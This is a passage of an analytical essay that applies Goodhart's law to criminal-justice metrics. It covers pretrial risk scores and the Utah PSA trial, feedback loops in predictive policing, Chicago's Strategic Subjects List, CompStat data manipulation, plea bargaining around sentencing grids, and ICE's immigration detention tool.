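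Tools that guide treatment come closer to Garrabrant's original definition, which requires somebody to act on the proxy itself. COMPAS counts vocational problems towards its violence score, so an agency might try to find offenders jobs. This should help if unemployment leads to violence, but if addiction causes both, a job could lower the score without reducing the violence. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) warns against confusing correlation with causation in this way. Regression, the method behind most risk tools, finds factors that accompany crime but cannot by itself show which of them cause it.

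Risk scoring is therefore an example of causal Goodhart, though not quite the one Garrabrant was looking for, because the court or agency intervenes rather than the formula. It is stronger evidence against his view that such errors are easy to avoid, because validating a tool in the usual way may mean counting a self-fulfilling forecast as a success.

### The Utah trial

The PSA could have this effect only if it leads judges to detain people they would otherwise release. Imai and colleagues have unusually good evidence on this from a randomised trial in four Utah counties. The trial covered 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. A lottery determined whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA, so the same judges made decisions both with and without it.

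The judges worked from documents, with no hearing and no lawyers. They read the charges and a short sworn statement by the police, and could look up the defendant's criminal history. In cases selected by the lottery, they also saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on local policy. Defendants could not know what the judge had seen, so the PSA could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. "Release" in the trial means that the judge did not require cash bail. Some defendants counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, and some who were given cash bail paid it and went home.

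The researchers could compare each decision with the PSA's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. They counted rearrests over the following two years:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of cases, PSA hidden | Rearrested | Share of cases, PSA shown | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
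| Not release | Release | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Not release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

The judges were much harsher than the tool. When the PSA recommended release, they set cash bail in about 80 per cent of cases if they could not see the PSA and about 72 per cent if they could. These disagreements made up 52.7 and 46.1 per cent of all cases in the two groups, respectively.

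When the PSA recommended against release, judges set bail in about 85 per cent of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 84 per cent if they had. The PSA made judges more lenient towards people it favoured, but there is no sign that it made them harsher towards the rest. If it caused few detentions, it cannot have caused many self-fulfilling ones, so the harm that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe was more likely to come from the judges' own habits in these counties. High scores might have more influence in a county where judges normally release most defendants.

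The average rearrest rate, weighted by group size, was about 16 per cent without the PSA and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only about five extra releases per 100 cases, so the trial is too small to show how they affected crime.

The table also cannot show whether bail worked. Among people whom the PSA rated favourably but whose judge did not see it, 14.0 per cent of those given bail were rearrested, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released. The judges may have noticed warning signs that the PSA leaves out, or bail may have disrupted people's lives and led to more crime. The lottery cannot separate these explanations because it determined whose file included a PSA, not who received bail.

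### The triage score

Imai and colleagues' proposed solution is to judge each decision by its results under both options. A "triage score" would give a person's chance of belonging to each of the four groups, and the court would attach a value to each decision in each group. In their application to Utah, a crime after release costs 1. Cash bail costs c, and a crime after bail costs a further k, which lies between 0 and 1. The framework also includes regret, r, for setting bail when the person would have avoided arrest anyway. A smaller regret, rk, applies to releasing someone who would also have avoided arrest on bail. The values are then:

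| | Release | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −rk | −c − r |
| Preventable | −1 − rk | −c |
| Backlash | 0 | −c − k − r |
| New arrest either way | −1 | −c − k |

Let p₀ be the chance of arrest after release and p₁ the chance after bail. Averaging over the four groups shows that bail is the better choice if

(1 + r)(p₀ − kp₁) > c + r(1 − k).

If k is 0, the court gives no weight to crimes committed after it has set bail, and the rule becomes p₀ > (c + r)/(1 + r), an ordinary risk-score threshold. If k is 1, a crime counts equally under either decision, and the rule becomes p₀ − p₁ > c/(1 + r), so the court considers only how much bail reduces the chance of arrest. With c and r both at 0.1, the risk threshold is 18 per cent, and groups A and B in the invented example would both receive bail. Under the rule based on the effect, bail must reduce the risk by more than nine percentage points.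 Group A would still receive bail because its risk falls by 15 points, but the court would release group B without bail.

Nobody can observe the same person's behaviour under both decisions, so researchers cannot learn the sizes of the four groups from any dataset. Group A's rates of 30 and 15 per cent would be the same if it contained 70 safe people, 15 preventable cases, 15 who were arrested either way and no backlash. Imai and colleagues deal with this by adding a value for the actual outcome to a value for the outcome that did not happen. The average result then depends only on p₀ and p₁, which researchers can estimate.

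The table shows the drawback of this solution. Releasing a safe person carries a regret of rk even though the court has made no mistake, while releasing someone in the backlash group carries none. A judge might reasonably want to treat both releases as successes, but the additive form cannot do this while also assigning extra regret to a preventable crime.

The estimates are also valid only if the researchers saw everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the later outcome. This assumption cannot be checked directly, but it is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges there decided from files that the researchers obtained. The researchers used a language model to convert the police statements into numbers for the analysis.

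In the reanalysis, whether the PSA improves decisions depends on the values used to judge them. Decisions made with the PSA do better over a wider range of values when bail is treated as more harmful, as expected, since judges who saw it set less bail. The preferred system can change, or become unclear, when the court also counts crimes after bail or adds regret. Imai and colleagues also searched for simple rules that work best under each set of values. For missed hearings with a small amount of regret, the best rule used far less cash bail once missed hearings after bail also counted as a harm, which a conventional risk score ignores. The paper only provides a way to evaluate decisions and does not build a triage score that a court could use.

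### Risk as an input, and what else a court could measure

Defenders of risk tools can accept much of this criticism and still want the scores. Mayson, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, says algorithmic prediction is often more accurate than human judgment. Dobbie and Yang see algorithms as a possible way to reduce both detention and pretrial crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not reject the tools either. They point out that a judge's private hunch can also lead to a sentence that makes it come true, and that a hunch is much harder to examine than a formula.

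Risk also remains useful because detention cannot prevent more arrests than would have happened without it. If a group has a 3 per cent risk, detaining 100 of its members can prevent at most three of them from being arrested, so a low score supports release even when nobody knows the effect of detention. A high score supports detention less strongly, because it sets only an upper limit on the benefit. The Utah judges used the PSA in roughly this way, responding to its recommendations for release much more than to its warnings.

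Barabas and colleagues want courts to go further and treat even a bail hearing as a chance to intervene. They trace today's tools to the 1970s, when agencies turned from clinical treatment to statistical formulas based on fixed facts such as age and criminal history. These facts predict risk fairly well but give no guidance on what might lower it. Later tools added factors that a programme could change, including employment and drug use. The PSA again relies on fixed history, so it is short and easy to check, but the court has to work out what would help.

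A court needs evidence about effects to find out what helps. Few people would accept a lottery for detaining defendants whom a judge considers dangerous, but the near-random assignment of cases to judges already provides similar evidence for marginal cases. A lottery is easier to defend when a support programme has too few places for everyone who could benefit. The county should also record how long it detained each person, so that a developer can at least check whether convictions after detention predict new offences as well as other convictions do.

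Court reminders are the cheapest form of support to test. According to Dobbie and Yang, 17 per cent of released felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties missed a court date in 2009. If reminders cut that rate by a quarter, the largest reduction among the studies The Appeal mentions, it would fall by about four points. That drop is slightly larger than the increase Albright found when Kentucky released people automatically, although the two populations differ. Reminders would not prevent violence, so a court would still need some estimate of risk for the few defendants it has serious reason to fear.

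## Why can predictive policing seem to confirm its own forecasts?

Police patrols can make a forecast look true without changing anybody's behaviour, whereas detention can make one come true by changing what a person does next. Patrols can have this effect because officers record many of the crimes that the force later uses to check its forecasts. The force sends patrols to places with a lot of recorded crime, where officers notice offences that nobody would have recorded elsewhere, and those new records direct the next patrols.

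The strength of this loop depends on the type of crime. Victims report most burglaries, whereas police usually record a drug sale only if an officer comes across it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind "reported" incidents and the second "discovered" ones.

PredPol, the best-known forecasting program, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Its expected crime rate for an area at time t is

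μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is a background rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past record. Each record adds θ expected crimes in total, and ω sets how quickly that boost fades. If θ were 0.2, ten recorded burglaries would lead the program to expect two more. The formula contains nothing about who lives in the area. It also contains nothing about how many officers were there looking for crime.

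### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a crime record, and its colour shows whether the record comes from district A or district B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends its only officer to that district. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crime at the true local rate, and in the first version of the model nobody else reports any.

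Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn doesn't settle on an even split, because A's long-run share is random and depends on the starting balls. With ten of each colour, A's final share has about a one in 20 chance of falling outside 29 to 71 per cent. With 30 balls for A and ten for B, A's final share averages 75 per cent, so the loop preserves the imbalance that earlier policing created.

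If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the urn eventually sends the officer to B every day. Let x be B's current share of the balls. B's expected share of the new balls is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

When x is 0.5, this comes to 0.524, and when x is 0.524, it comes to 0.548. The result is above x for every split between the two districts, so B's share keeps growing until it reaches 1.

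This proof says where the urn ends up, but it may take a very long time to get there. If the force keeps every record and starts with ten from each district, then, chance aside, A would need about 35 billion records before B received 90 per cent of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when old records expire. Suppose that a force makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them in proportion to the previous month's finds:

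| Month | Patrols to A / B | Crimes found in A / B | Patrols to A / B with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 / 500 | 50 / 55 | 500 / 500 |
| 2 | 476 / 524 | 48 / 58 | 476 / 524 |
| 13 | 242 / 758 | 24 / 83 | 476 / 524 |
| 25 | 92 / 908 | 9 / 100 | 476 / 524 |
| 49 | 10 / 990 | 1 / 109 | 476 / 524 |

By month 25, the record shows about 11 times as much crime in B as in A, although B's true rate is only a tenth higher. A commander who checked the forecast against new records would think it accurate, since it placed nearly all the crime in B and officers found it there. Real programs use more than a month of records but less than the full history. Ensign and colleagues, for example, trained their simulation of PredPol on the previous 180 days.

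In the last column, the force divides the number of crimes found in each district by the number of patrols it sent there. Fifty crimes from 500 patrols and 48 from 476 both give about 10 per cent, so sending more patrols to a district no longer makes it look more criminal. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 900 patrols and the other gets 100. The patrols find 90 crimes in the first and ten in the second. The force discards each record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols, so on average it keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the ten, or nine from each district. A police force could filter its data this way before giving them to a commercial program, without seeing the program's code.

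The researchers tested the correction on drug crime data from Oakland, California. One of their two districts began with 609 recorded incidents and the other with seven, although estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first. The estimates implied that 61 per cent of patrols should go to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the ordinary urn came to send every patrol there, while the corrected urn approached 61 per cent.

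The correction assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true rate wherever it goes. If officers in one district ignore half the offences they would record in the other, dividing by patrols does not remove that error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in such cases.

### When residents report crime too

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues also solve this version of the urn. If s is the share of patrols that the lower-crime district should get, the share it ends up with is

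(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ].

Here κ is the two districts' combined rate of reports divided by the difference between their rates of discovered crime, after weighting each kind of record. If both kinds of record are accurate and count equally, κ is 21 for districts with rates of 10 and 11 per cent. The busier district then gets 53.6 per cent of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4. For the Oakland pair in the last example, the formula gives 66 per cent instead of 61.

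According to the paper, reports cannot remove the error entirely, but the remaining error in these cases is only one to five percentage points, far from sending every patrol to one place. The simulated PredPol was less stable than the urn, though, and still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in its data. All of this also assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere.

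### Oakland and Bogotá

Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who both worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), drew attention to the loop with a 2016 simulation of PredPol in Oakland. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, they ran the published algorithm on police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users live, based on census data and a national health survey.

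Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

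That result involves no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduced a record that was already skewed. Lum and Isaac then let the simulated police find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm recommended those places more and more strongly. HRDAG notes that this would happen even if the initial records had been representative.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason not to apply the Oakland figures to burglary. HRDAG answers that it chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent check on police records, and that its argument covers any data that officers or residents record unevenly. It also defends its use of home addresses on the grounds that about 65 per cent of the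 incidents involved possession and people mostly use drugs indoors.

A study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues shows how relying on victims' reports alone can go wrong. According to Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes across the city using each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some based on how often victims there go to the police. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) adds that the reporting rates came from a regular Bogotá Chamber of Commerce survey covering 19 districts.

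Akpinar and colleagues tested two forecasting methods, one like PredPol's and the other a simple moving average. Both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report crime. The simulation did not dispatch officers, so feedback cannot explain the error. Police decisions can add to the error, because a victim's report becomes a crime record only if the police accept it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all.

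### Which part is causal Goodhart?

The Bogotá error is label bias, since it was in the data before any forecast was made. The feedback loop is causal Goodhart, because the police force itself alters the records that link crime to forecasts. Crime normally produces those records, but patrols guided by the forecasts add records that do not reflect more crime. This classification is an inference, since neither Ensign and colleagues nor HRDAG discusses the four variants.

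In an experiment that Semsar and colleagues also describe, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on artificial crime scattered at random, so the starting data favoured no area. After 48 simulated days of patrols, clear hotspots had appeared. When the researchers removed the feedback from the patrols, none formed. Semsar and colleagues object that officers could visit only the ten top-ranked areas, so the cause might be a shortage of police rather than PredPol's formula. That distinction matters to a city choosing between programs, but in either case the hotspots came from the force's own patrols.

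In a real city, both problems usually exist together and can't be separated using a map of forecasts alone. The Markup (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of US police agencies and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. This is stronger evidence of where the program actually sent police than a simulation would be. But real differences in crime, uneven reporting and feedback could each produce such a pattern. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing the records of similar areas to reveal unusual reporting, but warns that a gap in reporting doesn't show how much crime is missing.

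### The Baltimore simulation

Before forecasting programs, many police forces used hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters. To criticize PredPol fairly, we have to ask whether it is worse than hot spots policing. Semsar and colleagues compared the two for Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and used real crime records. It compared PredPol with two hot spots maps, one based on the past month of crimes and the other on at least a year. Its eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crime or aggravated assault only) and whether residents reported any of it. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75 per cent chance, and so on. Only crimes that officers detected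 or residents reported entered the data for the next day.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared their average shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But its gaps widened in more settings than those of the hot spots maps on two of the three comparisons below, and tied for the most on the other:

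| Settings, out of eight, in which the gap widened | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, although the one-month map's gaps usually grew fastest on the last measure. By the final day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city might therefore prefer PredPol after a one-year pilot and regret it later. The simulation doesn't show whether that would happen, because the researchers stopped it at 300 days to avoid confusing feedback with changes in crime itself.

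The feedback loop amplifies patterns already in the crime record, so the direction of the racial gap in Baltimore depended on which offences the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, they drifted towards White ones in most settings, and Mount Vernon and Canton were among the places that most often got more police than their share of crime would justify. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

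Semsar and colleagues treat police records as a complete list of crimes and, in the settings with reports, assume that residents everywhere report 40 per cent of them. Their "accuracy" therefore measures agreement with records that may be skewed. They also assume that patrols never deter crime. A real patrol that prevents burglaries reduces the number of reports, and the program would then send fewer officers. This could weaken or even reverse the feedback loop for crimes that victims report.

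### The Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested PredPol's method with police officers in Los Angeles and Kent, England. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

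Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later examined the arrests on the trial's test days, of which there were 124 in the Foothill division, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division did not rise. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime were similar or lower:

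| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the boxes | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but the days were assigned at random, so it is hard to attribute the result to a biased choice of days.

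The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed than an analyst's map did, but it did not test whether the analyst's maps were fair. It is also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, and both sets of maps presumably drew on the same growing record. If patrols on algorithm days had distorted that record, the distortion would have affected both sets of maps and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Testing for a loop would require using the algorithm in some districts and an analyst in others for a year or more, with separate data for each district.

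A strong feedback loop was unlikely with these crimes anyway, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force applies the method to arrests or to crimes that officers can choose to ignore. Their own figures support the warning, since the algorithm's boxes would have fed back about twice as many records as the analyst's if arrests had been the input.

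A second field experiment, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), likewise found no excess arrests of racial minorities during the study period. It also found that foot patrols significantly reduced crime in the hotspots while car patrols did not, so some of these patrols deter crime.

It is less clear how much forecasting itself adds. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful fall in property crime. It contrasts this with Atlanta, where crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two pilot zones and the police extended PredPol to the whole city. That before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence than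 a randomised trial, because crime in a zone tends to fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

### Chicago's list

Forecasts about people can feed back in a similar way. In March 2013, the Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List because they seemed especially likely to become homicide victims. The score counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

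The police gave district commanders the names but little guidance. In ten of the 22 districts, officers were simply to contact listed people if they noticed them. More than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed did not mention the list. According to Oakland North, one listed man, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned of the list when an officer arrived unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes.

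Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed over the following year, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after the list appeared, but the decline had begun months earlier.

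If officers did search the list for suspects, it would have seemed accurate to anyone who judged it by arrests. A guilty person on the list would have been more likely to be arrested than an equally guilty person who wasn't on it. An arrest could also raise someone's score in later versions, since each group arrest can add a link to a person who is later killed. This would be causal Goodhart, because using the list would have distorted the arrest record.

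The study cannot establish that this happened. Chicago refused to choose names by lottery, so the researchers had to weight the comparison group to resemble the listed people. Even after weighting, the listed people's average risk score was 269, against 209 for the comparison group, and the researchers had to adjust for the difference. Police staff had also used their own intelligence to decide who went on the list, and may have picked people they already suspected of shootings. The extra arrests would then reflect real differences in behaviour. The finding on victims is easier to interpret. Whatever the quality of the forecasts, the police had no clear plan for protecting the people they named.

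### Breaking the loop

A police force can weight the crimes its officers find by the number of patrols only if it knows where those officers have been. This seems practical, because officers in the Los Angeles trial used their car computers to log each time they entered or left a box. The harder problem is that the weights don't correct for what officers choose to notice once they arrive.

A police force can check the forecast by sending some patrols to random places, because the choice of those places does not depend on the record. This method detects large errors sooner than small ones. With 50 random patrols a month in each of two districts, a force could distinguish crime rates of 10 and 20 per cent in about two months, but would need more than 12 years to distinguish 10 from 11 per cent. Random patrols also spend time in places where the force expects little crime.

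Using only residents' reports keeps officers' discoveries out of the data, but some districts under-report crime, as in Bogotá. A survey of victims can show which districts do, and the force can adjust for that. Residents report few drug crimes, so for those the force would need random patrols or a health survey like the one in the Oakland study.

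## Who games legal scores, and what does it do to them?

Patrols can distort a crime record unintentionally, but some people distort records and scores on purpose because the numbers affect something they care about, such as a promotion, a plea bargain or a release date. This is adversarial Goodhart if their aims differ from those of the authority using the numbers. Mathematical research on gaming mostly studies the people being scored, but in criminal justice the best evidence is about the police.

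### Police commanders and crime targets

In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their latest crime figures. Many other US forces copied it. CompStat puts pressure on the people who produce the records that forecasting programs and risk tools later use, though it doesn't forecast anything itself.

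*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers said this pressure had led some commanders to manipulate crime statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, and some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. An independent audit commissioned by the department later confirmed that there was manipulation.

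Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, explains why even a conscientious officer might respond badly to such targets. In Eckhouse's model, an officer can shirk, take on long-term work such as a complex investigation, or do something quick that is sure to count. Quick work includes minor arrests and reclassifying reported crimes. A supervisor checks with probability m and imposes a penalty z on anyone with nothing to show. Long-term work succeeds with probability p, and a stalled investigation looks just like idleness. If S, L and Q are the values of the three options to the officer when nobody checks, their values under monitoring are:

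shirking: S − mz

long-term work: L − (1 − p)mz

quick work: Q

Take an officer for whom S is 4.5, L is 4 and Q is 3, with a penalty of 10 and investigations that succeed half the time:

| Chance of a check | Shirking | Long-term work | Quick work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Under moderate checking, this officer does the investigation instead of shirking. If the checking doubles, the officer makes minor arrests or alters reports instead, although both the officer and the supervisor prefer the investigation.

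To test the model, Eckhouse studied 47 large-city police departments from 1990 to 2013, comparing each city before and after it adopted a CompStat-style system and removing changes that affected all the cities in the same year. Manipulation is hard to measure because usually only the altered record survives. But police can mark a reported crime as "unfounded", meaning they concluded it did not happen, and the FBI publishes those figures. Eckhouse argues that police have an excuse to mark rapes as unfounded, but not car thefts or murders, because of the common but mistaken belief that rape reports are often false. If CompStat simply improved record-keeping, the share of reports marked unfounded should change for all three crimes.

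| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Minor arrests per year, New York excluded | About 3,600 more |
| Minor arrests per year, New York included | About 20,000 more |
| Reported rapes marked unfounded | 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points more |
| Reported car thefts marked unfounded | No significant change |
| Reported murders marked unfounded | No significant change |
| Serious crimes recorded per year | No significant change |

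The extra 3,600 arrests are about 12 per cent of all arrests for minor offences in a typical city and year. The increase in the share of rapes recorded as unfounded is roughly a quarter of the average share, which was 6.8 per cent. That increase probably understates manipulation, because the test cannot detect an officer who records a robbery as a theft or talks a victim out of reporting.

Another change, such as one in city politics, may have coincided with CompStat in some cities, though Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime before adoption. The estimate for serious crime is also too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of several thousand offences a year. But downgrading lowers recorded crime, so a flat record is unlikely to hide a real fall in crime.

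Pasha studied small and medium-sized cities over 14 years and found some reduction in crime with CompStat, along with more arrests of Black people, especially juveniles. But crime trends in the cities that adopted it seem to have been different even before adoption. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* credits the system with a 77 per cent fall in crime in New York. Downgrading alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but a before-and-after figure from one city can't show that CompStat caused it.

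These cases fit what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The chief rewards commanders for low recorded crime, and some commanders reduce the recorded figure without reducing crime. In a footnote about a teacher who changes pupils' grades, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a teacher who is the regulator from one who is an agent. By the same distinction, a commander who hides robberies from a chief who wants fewer robberies is an adversary. A chief who orders the downgrading is manipulating his own metric, which is causal Goodhart, unless he is deceiving the mayor or the voters who rely on it.

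In 2002, under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime, New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other misdemeanours. According to Eckhouse, police noticed the pattern only after the attacker confessed. A forecasting program using those records would have missed the pattern too. Where commanders downgrade burglaries, a program that forecasts burglary will direct too few patrols to those areas. Extra minor arrests will raise people's rankings on any list that counts arrests.

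Richardson and colleagues examined 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal practices. In nine of them, police data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting system, and in Chicago it went directly in. This is good evidence of exposure to bad data, but the study did not measure how much the forecasts changed.

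### Charges and plea bargains

Prosecutors and defence lawyers can alter what a score measures without anyone falsifying a document. Many US courts use sentencing grids, which recommend a sentencing range based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The prosecutor can drop or reduce a charge in return for a guilty plea (charge bargaining), or the two sides can agree on a fact that moves the case to a different part of the grid (fact bargaining).

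Suppose a sentencing grid recommends two years for selling less than 500 grams of a drug and five years for 500 grams or more. Police seize 520 grams. The prosecutor wants to avoid a trial and the defendant wants a shorter sentence, so they agree to tell the court it was 490. If lawyers do this often, cases will pile up just below 500 grams. An analyst could detect this by comparing the weights in laboratory reports with those in plea agreements. If 100 of 200 seizures near the threshold weighed 500 grams or more but only 40 of the agreements list such a weight, bargaining probably moved about 60 cases below the threshold.

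Whether this is adversarial depends on the goal of whoever wrote the grid. If a legislature wanted sentences to follow the amount sold, the lawyers have defeated its purpose. If it gave prosecutors discretion to soften harsh results, the lawyers may be doing what it intended.

The same bargains affect risk tools. Suppose a 19-year-old with another charge pending is arrested for robbery. The PSA's points table gives him two points towards the violence flag for a violent offence, one more for being under 21 when the offence is violent, and one for the pending charge. The total of four is enough for the flag. If the charge is theft, he gets only one point. Police usually choose the first charge, so they can affect the score before a prosecutor sees the case.

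Plea bargains also affect later scores, because the PSA counts convictions. A man who pleads guilty to disorderly conduct after a fight will have a milder record than one who did the same thing but whose lawyer could not get the assault charge reduced. The second man's higher score then partly reflects his lawyer's bargaining. We know that lawyers bargain around grids, but not how much their bargains distort forecasts of rearrest.

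If a court uses a language model to sort or summarise filings, a party also has a reason to write for the model instead of the judge.

### The immigration detention tool

Officials who want a particular answer from a tool can steer it through the information they enter. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013 to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The tool used database records and interview answers to rate each person's flight risk and danger to the public, then made a recommendation. An officer could disagree, and a supervisor made the final decision.

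*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) studied 33,413 cases from the New York area between 2013 and 2019. Officers had to record "special vulnerabilities", such as serious illness or being the only carer for a child. They recorded very few, though the categories were broad. Some may have left the boxes blank to make detention easier, but haste would produce the same result. The entries had limited influence, since by 2019 ICE was detaining without bond about 85 per cent of the people officers had marked as vulnerable.

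Officers had little need to falsify answers, because they could reject the tool's recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that they did this well over half the time when the tool recommended release, but almost never when it recommended detention. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) found that ICE then changed the tool's scores and thresholds so that supervisors would override it less often. Some traits that had counted as low risk became moderate risk. These changes made the tool agree more often with the people using it, but that isn't evidence that it measured risk better.

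The best-known changes were to the tool's recommendations. It could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. Koulish and Evans date the removal of the bond recommendation to February 2015, under President Obama. ICE removed the release recommendation on 5 June 2017, under President Trump. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security confirmed the second change and said it aligned the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

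Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than 90 per cent of cases. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 to 5 per cent of decisions. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those rejections. The sudden drop in releases is strong evidence that the new software changed decisions, although Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

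When an authority changes its own metric in this way, the failure is causal Goodhart. In June 2017, ICE changed what the tool recommended for low-risk people without having learned that they had become dangerous, so officers could infer much less about risk from the recommendation. An officer who entered false answers to get the same result, against the agency's wishes, would be an adversary.

Causal Goodhart is the best label only if ICE's goal was still the tool's original purpose of matching detention to risk. ICE may no longer have wanted that. If its goal was to detain nearly everyone, the tool served that goal and there was no Goodhart effect. But Congress gave ICE a choice between detention and release for many of these people, and the regulations require a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk. If we treat Congress as the regulator, ICE is an agent with different aims,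 and the failure is adversarial.

Koulish and Evans found that officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, before ICE altered it in June. They were then acting against the tool's stated purpose, though perhaps in line with what the new administration wanted. After the change, an officer could detain almost everyone by following the tool.

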